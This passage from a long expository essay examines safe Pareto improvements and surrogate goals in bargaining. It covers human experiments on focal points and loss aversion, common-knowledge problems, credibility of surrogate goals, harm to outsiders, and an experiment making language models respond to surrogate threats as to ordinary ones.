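This is mildly reassuring for Assumption 2. If a label has little influence on the original game, losing it should do little harm. But other cues still matter when interests conflict. In a 1992 experiment by Mehta and colleagues, which Isoni and colleagues also review, two players held four aces between them and could divide £10 only if they pooled all four, so holding more aces gave a player no extra power. When each player held two, 95% demanded £5. Among players who held only one, 48% demanded £5 and 33% demanded £2.50.

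Even an option that nobody should use can affect how people play. Cooper and colleagues (1993) studied a game with two equilibria, one favouring each player. The favoured player got 600 points and the other got 200, and both got nothing if they failed to coordinate. Players reached the row player's favourite equilibrium 19% of the time, but 63% of the time when the row player could first opt out, which would give each player 100 points. The row player has no good reason to opt out, because they can guarantee themselves 150 points on average by randomising between their two actions.

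This result also casts some doubt on Assumption 1, at least in the version that also removes actions dominated by a random mixture. The extra option seems to have worked by drawing attention to the row player. When Cooper and colleagues removed it and let the row player move first, without telling the column player what the move was, the figure was 62%. A token game where both drivers move at once might therefore go differently from an original game where one moves first, even if the second driver can't see the first one's move.

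### Experiments on rescaling

Parravano and Poulsen (2015), in *Stake size and the power of focal points in coordination games*, repeated the labelling experiment with all payoffs divided by ten or multiplied by three, changes that Assumption 2 treats as irrelevant. The rate of coordination stayed about the same when the players wanted different equilibria, but higher stakes made people more likely to coordinate on the labelled option when both equilibria were equally good for both players. So Assumption 2 held up better in the games that resemble bargaining, though an unchanged rate of coordination doesn't prove that the same player would have won each time.

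Adding or subtracting a constant had a larger effect. Feltovich (2011), in *The Effect of Subtracting a Constant from all Payoffs*, had people play two versions of Hawk–Dove (also called Chicken). In one version, every payoff was positive. In the other, Feltovich subtracted a constant from every payoff, so that players lost money only if both chose the aggressive action. People played the two versions substantially differently, whether they kept the same opponent or changed opponents. The differences were consistent with loss aversion, the tendency to give more weight to losses than to gains.

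Loss aversion can produce the worst failure in the table at the start of this section. Suppose the payoffs in Chicken are sums of money, and each driver feels a loss twice as strongly as a gain of the same size. A crash then counts as −18 in the original game and −4 in the token game. In the original, a driver would dare only if the chance of the other daring were below 9.5%. In the token game, the limit rises to 12.5%. If both drivers put the chance at 10%, both swerve in the original and get 3, but both dare in the token game and get −2. (The −2 stands for a lottery that includes a real crash. If the drivers double the losses within the lottery instead, the limit is about 10.3%, and the result is the same.)

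One can defend Assumption 2 by saying that these two games aren't really isomorphic. Feltovich, Iwasaki and Oda (2010) point out in *Payoff levels, loss avoidance, and equilibrium selection in the Stag Hunt* that the theory implies adding a constant makes no difference if the payoffs measure what the players actually care about, but whether it makes a difference when the payoffs are in money is an empirical question. The drivers could make the games match again by making a clash in the token game worth −3.25, which their representatives would feel as −6.5. But the drivers would first need to know how strongly their representatives feel losses.

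Another problem arises if one player reacts to a change in the game and the other doesn't expect that reaction. *Loss Aversion in Asymmetric Anti-Coordination Games* (Wen, Masschelein and Ratan, 2022) reports an experiment in which only one of the two players in Hawk–Dove faced a possible loss. Loss aversion affected that player's choices, but there was no sign that the other player anticipated this. Matching play requires both representatives to keep making the same choices, so a mistaken belief on either side could be enough to prevent it.

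These experiments were run on people, who have feelings about money, fairness and gender that a representative may lack. But they show that Assumption 2 can't be relied on to hold for human negotiators when their payoffs are measured only in money.

### Treating context as part of the game

Oesterheld and Conitzer anticipate the objection from focal points. They suggest treating context, if it matters, as information about the game beyond its actions and payoffs. Assumption 2 would then either not apply to that game or require the parties to translate the context along with the actions. They don't work out how to do this, and they assume that no relevant context exists. This follows a tradition in game theory of excluding labels "by fiat", as Crawford and colleagues note.

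The reply keeps the assumption defensible but makes it apply to fewer games. If Assumption 2 doesn't apply to any game with relevant context, it probably doesn't apply to most disputes between countries or companies, which have histories, reputations and customs. Aliceland and Bobbesia could rely on it only if their commissions would ignore all of these.

Translating the context preserves more of the theory. If the commissions would settle the dispute by a custom under which the last winner gives way, the parliaments could state in the new instructions that sending a leader counts as a claim under that custom. They wouldn't need to know who won last time, or even whether the commissions would follow the custom, but they would need to recognise that it might matter. In general, the parties can remain ignorant of how the representatives will settle the game only if they have a fairly complete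 list of what might influence the representatives.

The assumption could also become impossible to refute, because one could explain any mismatch by saying that the description of the game left something out. That explanation might be true, but it would not help a parliament decide beforehand whether a particular change was safe.

The parties can avoid much of this difficulty by leaving the original game as it is and changing only what follows from the result, as renegotiation programs do. The representatives then see the same ridge, history and names. However, they also know that a clash will do less damage, and they might bargain differently for that reason.

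AI developers could also build an agent that strips out the names, converts every game to a standard form and only then chooses an action, much like the representatives who look up their moves in a book. Such an agent would satisfy Assumption 2 by design. But it would ignore any label or custom that might have helped it avoid a clash in the original game.

### Language models with a surrogate goal

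Oesterheld and colleagues tested something similar in their experiments with surrogate goals. They tried to get a language model to respond to a threat to burn money exactly as it would to an ordinary threat.

Each of their 101 scenarios included three threats. In one, a dishonest company called ScamCo demands that David, a restaurant owner, pay for a listing in its directory. The ordinary threat is to spend money on spreading damaging rumours about him. The surrogate threat is to burn the same amount of ScamCo's own money. The third threat in each scenario is pointless, such as spending the money on baking pineapple pizzas, and the model should ignore it. GPT-4 wrote the scenarios, and the researchers filtered and corrected them.

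It took some work to obtain a useful baseline. Some models never gave in to any threat, so they would have matched perfectly without having a surrogate goal at all. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as much as to ordinary ones. The researchers therefore wrote a long prompt that told the models to give in to highly effective threats and ignore empty ones. They then collected 20 answers for each threat and compared four methods:

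- **A prompt** that explained the surrogate goal.
- **Fine-tuning** of GPT-3.5 on 69 scenarios, with the other 32 kept for testing.
- **The three-step procedure** of detecting a surrogate threat, translating it and answering the translation.
- **The same procedure with a fine-tuned translator**, which had practised on 71 scenarios.

To measure the match, the researchers took the probability that the model gave in to the surrogate threat after the change, subtracted the probability that it gave in to the ordinary threat before the change, squared the difference, and averaged the result over the scenarios. With only 20 answers to each threat, chance alone can create a large gap. If a model had a 50% chance of giving in to each threat, the two observed rates would typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers corrected for this, which is why some of their estimates are slightly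 below zero.

| | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Three steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match between surrogate and ordinary threats | Much worse | Best | Close second |
| Change in responses to ordinary threats | Large | None detected | None detected |
| Giving in to pointless threats | Varied between models | Generally no increase | No increase |
| Change in situations without threats | Just over 5%, or over 10% if the model answered without reasoning | About 9% | At most 1–5% |
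| Scores on tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding | Fell for some models | Little or no change | Little or no change |

The situations without threats were a separate set of 1,216, in which the model could stop money from burning for some other reason, such as a bush fire approaching a house full of cash. A model with a surrogate goal might start protecting money even when nobody is threatening to burn it, and fine-tuning and prompting both caused this more than the three-step procedure did. The prompt also made Claude 3 Opus do much worse on the tests of ability, apparently because the model refused to answer more often, but GPT-4's scores didn't fall. None of the methods changed the models' answers to questions about values and personality much, though GPT-4 refused far more of these questions when it had the prompt.

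Overall, the researchers favoured the three-step procedure. It resembles the agent that converts every game to a standard form, because the same model answers an ordinary threat in both cases. But it depends on good translation, and GPT-3.5 refused to translate so often that it produced usable answers in only 55 of the 101 scenarios. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 worked better on its own answers than on GPT-4's. This suits a safe Pareto improvement, which is meant to preserve the way the agent already bargains.

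A close match on average does not guarantee a close match in every scenario. The researchers note that an average squared difference of 0.001 would correspond to a gap of about 3 percentage points. But the same average could come from 100 scenarios with a perfect match and one with a gap of 32 points, and a threatener would have good reason to look for that scenario.

The scenarios were also simple. The models could only give in or refuse, and each surrogate threat had an obvious ordinary counterpart. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that someone facing a negative advertising campaign might respond with positive advertisements, but that it's unclear what the equivalent response to burnt money would be. In a dispute among three parties, an ordinary threat might draw in the third party when a surrogate threat would not.

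Most importantly, a language model made choices on only one side of each dispute. The threat was fixed text, so the experiments tested how the target responds to a given threat, not how two agents settle a game. Suppose Bob's agent gives in to 30% of threats of either kind, so its responses to the two match perfectly. If Alice would have made an ordinary threat in half of their disputes but makes a surrogate threat in 80%, Bob gives in to her in 24% of disputes instead of 15%. He may be worse off even though he no longer suffers any attacks.

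In a game like Chicken, each agent's choice also depends on what it expects the other to do. A model that answers as before could still crash if its opponent expected it to change. For more complicated cases, Oesterheld and colleagues propose measuring how much other agents can extract from the target with surrogate threats and with ordinary ones. This test would need a second agent that chooses its own threats and demands.

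## What must the parties know about each other and the changed game?

Because a representative's choice in Chicken depends on what it expects of the other, a safe Pareto improvement can fail even if both representatives follow their new instructions perfectly. The parties may need to know:

- that the commitment to the changed game is binding
- which outcomes of the two games correspond, and what they are worth to everyone
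- what the representatives now value
- that everyone else knows all of this too.

### Binding commitments and true payoffs

Suppose Aliceland gives up its army in return for only a promise that Bobbesia will do the same. If Bobbesia cheats, it invades and Aliceland gets −5. If the two countries would otherwise have gone to war, Aliceland gains 4 when Bobbesia keeps its word and loses 2 when it cheats, so the deal is worth making if the chance of cheating is below 2/3. But if Aliceland would otherwise have won the desert, it gains nothing when Bobbesia keeps its word and loses 7 when it cheats. So if Aliceland has any doubt about the promise, it has to estimate how likely war would have been without the deal, which SPIs are supposed to make unnecessary.

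The countries can solve this problem by each using a program that gives up the army only if the other country's program is identical, provided each is sure that the program it has read is the one that will run.

The parties also need to know each other's payoffs, though they don't need to know who would have won the original game. In the token game for Chicken with Concede, the row driver pays the column driver 5 when the column driver wins. If winning the original game was worth 6 to the column driver, the token game leaves that driver 1 worse off. The column driver could explain this and ask for a larger payment, but a driver for whom winning was worth only 5 could make the same claim, and the row driver couldn't tell the two apart. Not knowing payoffs is less of a problem for an SPI that changes only what happens after a clash, because the winner still gets the same prize.

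### What the representatives value

The next example uses the same payoffs for ordinary Chicken as before, but it does not come from the literature. Suppose the drivers fit thick bumpers, so that a crash is worth −2 to each instead of −9. Each driver tells its representative to keep treating a crash as −9. If the representatives play as they would have without the bumpers, each driver's payoff from a crash is 7 higher and nothing else changes.

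Now suppose that the representatives play the equilibrium with randomising, in which each dares just often enough to make the other indifferent between daring and swerving. Let p be the probability that Player 1 dares, and c the value that Player 2's representative puts on a crash. For Player 2's representative, daring is worth pc + 5(1 − p) and swerving is worth p + 3(1 − p). These are equal when

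p = 2/(3 − c).

Player 1 dares with probability 1/6 if c is −9 and 2/5 if c is −2. So Player 1's behaviour depends on what its representative believes about Player 2's representative.

| | Player 1 dares | Player 2 dares | Chance of a crash | Drivers' true expected payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original game, no bumpers | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 2.67, 2.67 |
| Bumpers, and both representatives know that the other values a crash at −9 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 2.8% | 2.86, 2.86 |
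| Player 1's representative thinks the other values a crash at −2, and the other doesn't realise | 2/5 | 1/6 | 6.7% | 3.13, 2.20 |
| The same, but Player 2's representative does realise | 2/5 | 0 | 0% | 3.80, 2.20 |
| Each thinks the other values a crash at −2, and neither realises that the other thinks so | 2/5 | 2/5 | 16% | 2.20, 2.20 |

In the last row, both representatives follow their instructions exactly, and a crash is much less harmful than in the original game. But crashes are almost six times as common, and each driver's expected payoff is lower. Each representative doubts that the other has adopted the instruction, and this doubt alone turns a safe improvement into a loss for both drivers.

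The third and fourth rows differ only in whether Player 2's representative knows about the other representative's mistake. If it knows, it expects Player 1 to dare 40% of the time. Daring is worthwhile only if that chance is below 1/6, so it always swerves. The outcome therefore depends on what the representatives believe about each other's beliefs, as well as what they believe about the payoffs.

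Other equilibria give different results. Player 1's representative might swerve because it expects an opponent who hardly minds crashing to be sure to dare. If Player 1 would have won the original game, the result changes from (5, 1) to (1, 5), and Player 2 gains 4 from the misunderstanding. A party may therefore prefer to leave some doubt about what its representative values.

### Common knowledge

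A fact is mutual knowledge if everyone knows it. It is common knowledge if everyone also knows that everyone knows it, everyone knows that, and so on without end. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, describes a case in which no finite number of these levels can substitute for common knowledge.

Two players each choose A or B. In the ordinary situation they both want to choose A, and in a special situation, which is less likely, they both want to choose B. If both choose the right action, each gets 1, and if both choose the wrong one, each gets 0. A player who chooses B alone loses 2, and the other gets 0. (Rubinstein's argument works for any payoffs in which choosing B alone costs more than successful coordination gains.)

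Only Player 1 learns which situation they are in. If it is the special one, Player 1's computer automatically messages Player 2's computer, which automatically confirms receipt. Player 1's computer then confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost, and the exchange stops when one does. The computers send 100 messages on average, so the players usually have dozens of levels of knowledge that the situation is special.

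Suppose Player 1 chooses A in the ordinary situation. If Player 2 receives no message, the situation is probably ordinary, so Player 2 also chooses A. Now suppose Player 1 knows that the situation is special but has received no confirmation of the first message. Either the message or its confirmation got lost. It is slightly more likely that the message did (50.25%), because the confirmation could only get lost if the message had arrived. If the message got lost, Player 2 will choose A. Choosing B is therefore worth at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 ≈ −0.51 to Player 1, while choosing A is worth 0, so Player 1 chooses A.

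Player 2 can reason the same way after receiving one message and hearing nothing more, and so can Player 1 after receiving one confirmation. The argument repeats at every level, so the players choose A no matter how many messages have arrived. If the situation were common knowledge, they could both choose B.

Relying on a changed game can be like choosing B in Rubinstein's game. Giving up an army is good if the other side does so too, and disastrous otherwise. Two countries that exchange confirmations of their new instructions over an unreliable channel could both keep their armies, even though each knows that the other has the instructions. DiGiovanni's agenda and Sauerberg and Oesterheld's papers do not mention Rubinstein's game, so this link is an inference, not an established result about SPIs.

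*Faulty Communication* finds that the result still holds with more realistic message timing and with more players. But *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) shows that the players can coordinate on the riskier action with only mutual knowledge if a mediator informs both of them in the same way and messages fail rarely enough. People may also not follow such a long chain of reasoning, though an AI representative might.

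The parties should therefore avoid private confirmations. When two countries sign a treaty in the same room, each can see the other sign and see that the other is watching. A server that publishes both countries' programs at the same moment could have a similar effect, if both countries trust it and each knows that the other does.

### Making a surrogate goal believable

An agent can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, but the threatener has to believe the agent has it. Baumann pointed out in *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats* that the kind of threat an agent faces depends on what the threatener thinks the agent cares about. Pretending to have a surrogate goal might therefore work as well as having one if the threatener believed it, but threateners know that a target could pretend, so they have little reason to take its word for it.

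If the surrogate goal is genuine but the threatener thinks it is a ruse, the threatener will threaten the original goal. Baumann argues that this is no worse than having no surrogate goal, because the agent responds to ordinary threats as before. That is true only if those responses really are unchanged. Bob might have made his agent less willing to give in to ordinary threats, to encourage Alice to threaten the surrogate goal. Oesterheld and colleagues note that if Alice then ignores the surrogate goal, perhaps out of incompetence, Bob has changed how his agent bargains and may get nothing in return.

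Once an agent truly cares about preventing platinum spheres, it has a reason to hide this, because telling people invites threats. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change of goal before making it. He also suggests building AI systems with a surrogate goal from the start, and mentions that a threatener might one day be able to check an AI's goals by running a faithful simulation of it.

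Without such tools, observers usually learn what an agent cares about by watching what it does. Baumann, in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, argues that this conflicts with how a surrogate goal should work. An agent that often takes steps to avoid death gives observers strong evidence that it cares about survival. But a surrogate goal should not interfere with the agent's other goals, so the agent should devote no resources to it in ordinary life. Observers will then see plenty of evidence for the original goal and none for the surrogate goal, so they will threaten the original goal.

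Baumann's earlier post proposed preventing interference by making the goal dormant, so that the agent cares about spheres only if somebody creates them as part of a threat. This sharpens the conflict because the goal has no visible effect until a threat arrives. It also requires the agent to distinguish threats from offers to trade, which Baumann considers quite difficult.

The three-step procedure for language models illustrates the conflict. It interfered least with the models' other behaviour, so someone watching a model in everyday use would have the least evidence of the goal. But the procedure consists of separate steps in readable code, which its owner could show to a threatener. The threatener would still have to trust that the same code was running when the threat arrived.

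An agent could deliberately waste resources on the surrogate goal to prove that it has the goal. For example, Bob's agent might pay to stop strangers from burning their money. This makes the goal more believable but uses more resources, and Baumann would prefer AI systems whose goals are transparent to everyone.

A longer version of *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* adds that people often infer goals from groups rather than individuals. In a fight, your opponent assumes that you don't want a punch in the face because nobody does. If you claim to be more afraid of a light tap on the chest, your opponent is unlikely to believe you. A surrogate goal might then work only if much of the population adopted it, and Baumann suggests that this may partly explain why surrogate goals are so rare in practice. A punch can also knock you out and stop you from hitting back, and it's hard to see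 how a tap on the chest could credibly be made to do the same.

### Threatener-neutrality

Even a fully believable surrogate goal can change how attractive threats are. Baumann calls a change of goals threatener-friendly if it makes threats more attractive, threatener-hostile if less, and threatener-neutral if neither. He recommends staying as close to neutral as possible, because a friendly change encourages extortion and a hostile one gives threateners a reason to punish the agent. They would direct that punishment at the original goal, since that is all the agent cares about when it decides whether to change.

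Neutrality is hard to achieve because the target has to know how difficult each threat is for the threatener to carry out. A threat to make a platinum sphere may be easier to carry out than a threat to kill somebody, because making the sphere is legal. Better mining could make it easier still, and the difficulty varies between threateners. Baumann suggests choosing a surrogate goal similar enough to the original that the same events make both easier or harder to threaten.

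### When the threatener's costs are private

*Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models a case where only the threatener knows these costs. The target first decides whether to give in and lose R. If it refuses, the threatener can carry out the threat, in which case the target loses T and the threatener gets a payoff of θ. If θ is known to be negative, the target can safely refuse, because the threatener won't carry out the threat. But θ might be positive, for instance because carrying out threats builds a useful reputation. When the target doesn't know θ, it should give in if R is less than T times the probability that θ is at least 0. If R is 10 and T is 100, the target gives in when that probability is above 10%. If the probability is 5%, the target refuses and loses 100 one time in twenty.

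Now add a perfectly credible surrogate goal. Carrying out a threat against the original goal gives the threatener θ_O, and carrying out one against the surrogate goal gives it θ_S. The threatener targets the surrogate goal if θ_S is larger. If p is the probability that the threatener ends up carrying out its threat, the target gains on average

p × T × P(θ_S > θ_O).

The target also loses something, because a threatener with a cheaper threat can demand more. To measure this, Baumann uses the Nash bargaining solution, which chooses the deal that maximises the product of the two sides' gains compared with having no deal. Suppose carrying out the threat costs the threatener C, and let k, between 0 and 1, measure how credible the threat is. If the target pays R, it gains kT − R and the threatener gains kC + R. The product is greatest when R = k(T − C)/2, so every unit that the threatener saves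 on its threat raises the payment by k/2. The target's expected loss is therefore

k/2 × E[max(θ_S − θ_O, 0)].

In Baumann's example, θ_O and θ_S are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and θ_S is higher by μ on average. The table applies his formulas to a fully credible threat (k = 1) that the threatener carries out 5% of the time.

| μ | Chance that the threat targets the surrogate | Gain if T = 100 | Gain if T = 10 | Bargaining loss |
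|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 76% | 3.80 | 0.38 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 92% | 4.61 | 0.46 | 1.03 |
| 3 | 98% | 4.92 | 0.49 | 1.50 |

If the threatened harm is 100, the surrogate goal is clearly worthwhile, and of these four values the target does best with μ = 2. If the harm is only 10, the surrogate goal costs more than it saves in every row. (A surrogate that was less attractive than the original could still bring a tiny net gain, but threateners would seldom choose it.)

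Without private information, the target would only have to make the surrogate goal slightly more attractive than the original. With private information, Baumann concludes, the target cannot keep the bargaining loss arbitrarily small while making deflection very likely. Such a surrogate goal is no longer an SPI in the strict sense, even if it helps on average, because a target that would have given in anyway now gives up more and gets nothing in return.

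The threatener may also be unsure how much the target cares about the surrogate goal. The companion note *Surrogate goals under uncertainty* (Baumann, 2019) considers a threatener who knows how vulnerable the original goal is but has only a rough estimate for the surrogate. Suppose the estimate follows a lognormal distribution, and threatening a target of vulnerability x is worth 1 − 1/x to the threatener, so that threatening someone who barely cares is very bad for the threatener. With a standard deviation of 1 on the logarithmic scale, the median estimate for the surrogate has to be 1.6 times the vulnerability of the original goal before the threatener will switch to threatening the surrogate, and with a standard deviation of 2 it has to be 7.4 times.

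Some threateners might instead prefer uncertainty, because they gain a lot if the target turns out to be very vulnerable. Baumann doesn't claim to know which case is realistic. He also assumes that the degree of uncertainty is common knowledge, which may be a strong assumption when the parties can't read each other's goals.

### Paying the threatener to take a risk

DiGiovanni describes a more general way to make surrogate threats attractive. The target can keep its values if it has the right policy for responding to threats. The policy is α-concession-equivalent if the target is exactly as likely to give in to a surrogate threat as to an equally credible threat against the original goal that would cost the threatener α times as much to carry out. With α = 1.25, for example, a threat to burn $80 works as well as a threat to spend $100 on hostile advertisements.

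If the threatener is certain that the policy is genuine, an α just above 1 is enough. A higher α can compensate a threatener who has doubts. Suppose Alice wants something worth $300 to her, and Bob's agent gives in to half of her ordinary threats. Carrying one out costs her $100, and she always follows through, so an ordinary threat is worth 0.5 × $300 − 0.5 × $100 = $100 to her. If she is only 90% sure that the policy is genuine, and the agent would otherwise ignore surrogate threats, then threatening to burn $100 is worth $80 to her.

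| Alice's confidence that the policy is genuine | α needed before she prefers the surrogate threat |
|---|---|
| 100% | Just above 1 |
| 99% | 1.04 |
| 90% | 1.57 |
| Two thirds or less | No α is enough |

So α can make up for small doubts about credibility, but it also gives some people who would have left Bob alone a reason to threaten him. If his agent gave in half the time, threatening Bob used to be worthwhile only for prizes above $100. With α = 1.57, anyone who fully believes in the policy can profitably threaten him over any prize above $64.

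DiGiovanni also raises the possibility that a surrogate goal is easier to verify than other kinds of SPI. A counterpart might only have to check that the AI's goal has changed, not how its program would have responded to every other program. It is an open question whether that check is enough.

### Promises that can be checked afterwards

Many of these difficulties arise because the parties have to know what is going on inside a representative. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld avoid this requirement by using only promises that other players or an outsider can check by watching the game. They study three types of such promises.

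The simplest is disarmament, a promise not to take certain actions. In one example, Alice and Bob are negotiating a contract, and each makes a low, medium or high demand. Alice, a lawyer, hides loopholes in the small print by default, so Bob insists on a simple contract, which leaves less room for loopholes but is worse for both in other ways. If Alice credibly promises not to use loopholes, Bob can accept a more complicated contract. They still have to settle who demands how much, but both payoffs are exactly 1 higher whatever happens. With the paper's payoffs, Bob is indifferent between the two types of contract once the loopholes are gone, but a strict proof requires him to prefer the complicated one at least slightly. The promise also assumes that somebody will recognise a loophole if Alice breaks her word.

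No simple rule determines when disarmament can produce an SPI. Checking whether a particular disarmament is an SPI is as hard as deciding whether two networks are identical apart from their labels, and no known method does this quickly in every case. Deciding whether any disarmament would be an SPI is NP-complete, and so probably even harder.

For token games, the second type, there is a clear answer for two players, which depends on how many different efficient payoff pairs the representatives might reach by default. An outcome is efficient if no lottery over the original game's outcomes would make one player better off without hurting the other.

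| Efficient payoff pairs they might reach | Does a token game SPI exist? |
|---|---|
| None | Yes |
| One, which gives each player its highest or lowest payoff | Yes |
| One, which gives one player its highest payoff and the other something in the middle | Only if the first player's lower payoffs can all rise without changing the other's |
| One, which gives both players something in the middle | No |
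| Two or more | No |

The table leaves out games in which default play can lead to only one payoff pair. An efficient payoff pair must stay unchanged, as (8, 0) does in Chicken with Concede, and a linear rescaling that leaves two different payoffs unchanged leaves all payoffs unchanged.

This rules out the Demand Game. The two countries never get more than 2 between them, so (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) are all efficient, and no token game is an SPI. The original solution worked only because the commissions acted on altered payoffs, so Aliceland and Bobbesia can't replace their instructions with a token game. They need either some way to see what their commissions value or the third type of promise.

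Sauerberg and Oesterheld call this type default-remapping. A player reveals how it would have played the original game and promises to act on this in a particular way. Sometimes one player can do this alone. In one of their games, the row player by default chooses between two tempting actions, T1 and T2, and the column player responds cautiously. The row player can promise to play R1 if it would have played T1, and R2 if it would have played T2. The column player then no longer needs to be cautious, and both do better in every case. Finding such a promise is NP-hard in general.

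If all players can reveal their defaults, an SPI exists whenever the representatives might reach an outcome that isn't efficient. In the Demand Game, the countries could promise to send only their leaders if both would have sent their armies, and otherwise to do what they would have done. The result follows from Assumption 1 alone, because the representatives don't play a second game and so nobody has to assume they would play it the same way as the first.

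Sauerberg and Oesterheld acknowledge that assuming a player can credibly reveal its default is a strong assumption. They suggest that it could hold if it is common knowledge that the player intends to copy a public figure's strategy or follow the advice of a forthcoming paper, because everyone can later check the strategy or the advice. A commission's own account of what it would have done is much harder to check. If both commissions claim "we would have sent the army" and the result is now only a clash of leaders, each can make that claim without risking a war.

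## Better for whom, and compared with what?

Even if each commission could prove what it would have done, the guarantee would hold only for the parties whose payoffs appear in the definition, and only when the changed game is compared with the original game played by default.

### Whose payoffs count

Oesterheld and Conitzer's definition ignores the representatives' own payoffs, so an SPI can seriously harm the representatives. DiGiovanni names single combat as an imperfect historical precedent for SPIs. Two armies may both be better off if each sends out a champion instead of fighting, but a champion who would have survived the battle may die in the duel.

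The question of whose payoffs count is harder when a party changes its own goals instead of a representative's. Suppose Bob changed his values so that Alice burning $100 upset him as much as her hostile advertisements would. If she burns the money, he loses nothing by his old values, but by his new values he loses as much as if she had run the advertisements. The guarantee uses the old values, so Bob can adopt a surrogate goal for good reasons and later find that it has done nothing for him.

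The definition leaves out outsiders too, and some of them may benefit from conflict. Suppose two bus companies want the same new route, and each leaves the decision to a manager, who can insist on the route or yield. If both insist, the companies fight a price war that is ruinous for them but gives passengers very cheap travel. If both yield, the companies share the route at normal fares.

The companies now agree that if both managers insist, the companies will share the route at normal fares but pay the managers as if there had been a price war. The managers therefore face the same incentives as before.

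| Managers' choices | Companies before | Passengers before | Companies now | Passengers now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both insist | −3, −3 | 10 | 1, 1 | 0 |
| Only the first insists | 2, 0 | 0 | 2, 0 | 0 |
| Only the second insists | 0, 2 | 0 | 0, 2 | 0 |
| Both yield | 1, 1 | 0 | 1, 1 | 0 |

If the managers play as before, the change is a safe Pareto improvement for the companies. When both managers insist, the companies gain 8 between them but the passengers lose 10, so the change does more harm than good.

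To cover the passengers, the definition would need a third payoff function, u₃, and the extra condition that

u₃(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u₃(Π(Γ)) with certainty.

The passengers wouldn't need a representative or any moves of their own. Theorem 3 would still apply, but the outcome correspondence would also have to be at least as good for them in every row. That requirement fails in the first row, where their payoff falls from 10 to 0.

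The companies could sometimes fix this by compensating the passengers. If a price war were worth only 6 to the passengers, each company could promise them 3 whenever both managers insisted. Each company would then get −2, which is still better than the −3 it gets from a price war. But when a price war is worth 10 to the passengers, each company would have to pay 5 and end up with −4, so it would prefer the price war.

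Someone also has to decide which outsiders to include and estimate what each outcome is worth to them. Adding an outsider can rule out some improvements but cannot make new ones possible, so the parties have a reason to include few of them.

Surrogate goals can also move harm onto outsiders. DiGiovanni defines a surrogate threat as one that would be bad for the threatener to carry out but would not harm the target's original goal. This definition does not rule out harm to anyone else. Bob could therefore give his agent the surrogate goal of preventing broken windows at a neighbour's shop. Alice might then threaten the neighbour's windows instead of Bob's business, and neither she nor Bob would be worse off.

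Proving that a change is an SPI doesn't guarantee that outsiders will gain from it, though they often do when two parties avoid a conflict, especially a war.

### What the default leaves out

Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the changed game with the original game as the representatives would have played it, but the parties might otherwise have done something else. Suppose Aliceland and Bobbesia would have signed a treaty to keep both armies at home, which would have given each of them 1. Instead, they hear about SPIs and adopt the changed game. Only Aliceland sends its leader, and Bobbesia gets 0. The proof is still correct, because Bobbesia would also have got 0 if the commissions had played the original game, but Bobbesia is worse off than it would have been under the treaty.

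Oesterheld discusses a more general form of this problem in the post *A gap in the theoretical justification for surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. As the Center on Long-Term Risk summarises it in its 2026 research agenda, an SPI may improve on every strategy in a particular set, but this doesn't explain why the parties should use it instead of a strategy outside that set.

DiGiovanni states the gap formally in an appendix to the agenda. Let P be the set of ways the parties might originally have played. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's framework, each member of P is a pair (Π, Γ). The game Γ is always the true one, while Π can be any way of playing games that satisfies Assumptions 1 and 2. An SPI replaces (Π, Γ) with (Π, Γˢ), and the proof establishes that

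for every Π, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ)).

Now let Γ* be any other game that the parties could have told their representatives to play. The proof does not establish that

for every Π and every Γ*, u(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ u(Π(Γ*)).

The treaty is one such Γ*, in which each commission's only action is to keep its army at home. If the changed game would have ended at (2, 0), Bobbesia does better under the treaty. Sometimes both parties would do better under another arrangement. In Chicken with Concede, the drivers could agree that the column driver concedes and the row driver pays 4, so that each gets 4. If their representatives would both have dared, the token game gives each driver only −2.

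No changed game could pass the second test for every party, because Aliceland and Bobbesia would each do better under instructions that gave it the whole desert. So it would be unfair to reject SPIs just for failing that test. But the parties still need a reason to choose the SPI over their other options, and knowing that it beats the default doesn't give them one.

The gap is easier to see when one party can act without anyone's agreement. Suppose Bob would lose 60 by giving in to Alice and 100 if she ran her advertisements. By default, his agent gives in half the time, so he loses 80 on average when threatened. With a surrogate goal he loses only 30 on average, because he loses nothing when the agent refuses and Alice burns her money.

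Bob could instead tell his agent never to give in. If this deters Alice, he loses nothing. If she carries out her threat anyway, he loses 100. Refusing is therefore better than the surrogate goal if the chance of her going ahead is below 30%. Bob doesn't need to know that chance to be sure that the surrogate goal beats the default, but he has to estimate it to choose between the surrogate goal and refusing.

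### Adopting the surrogate goal first

Oesterheld's post considers a solution, decision factorization, which splits one large decision into several smaller ones. Bob would first decide whether to adopt the surrogate goal, and only later whether to commit to anything else, such as always refusing. The table shows his average payoff, judged by his original values.

| Later policy and Alice's response | Without the surrogate goal | With the surrogate goal |
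|---|---|---|
| The agent gives in half the time | −80 | −30 |
| The agent always refuses, and Alice backs down | 0 | 0 |
| The agent always refuses, and Alice goes ahead | −100 | 0 |

If Bob first decides only whether to adopt the surrogate goal, he is choosing between the two columns. The right-hand column is at least as good in every row, so he doesn't need to know which row will apply. His earlier difficulty came from comparing −30 on the right with a different row on the left. He can still decide to refuse all threats after adopting the surrogate goal.

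This works only if the surrogate goal leaves the later decision unchanged. If the agent already has the goal when it makes that decision, it has the same reasons to give in or refuse as before. But suppose Bob sets the policy himself, knowing that he will add a surrogate goal afterwards. He will then lose nothing by refusing but still lose 60 by giving in, so he tells the agent always to refuse. In DiGiovanni's terms, an agent with no stake in the threats has set the demands. Alice, who would have got her way half the time, now never does, so the change is no longer safe for her.

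Even if Bob separates the decisions and makes them in the right order, he might lose an opportunity while he waits. Suppose a public refusal today would deter Alice, but installing the surrogate goal takes a month, and by then she will have committed to a threat. Bob loses nothing if he refuses today, but if he waits, his agent may give in half the time, for an average loss of 30. Separating the decisions is clearly a good idea only if the later options will still be available on the same terms.

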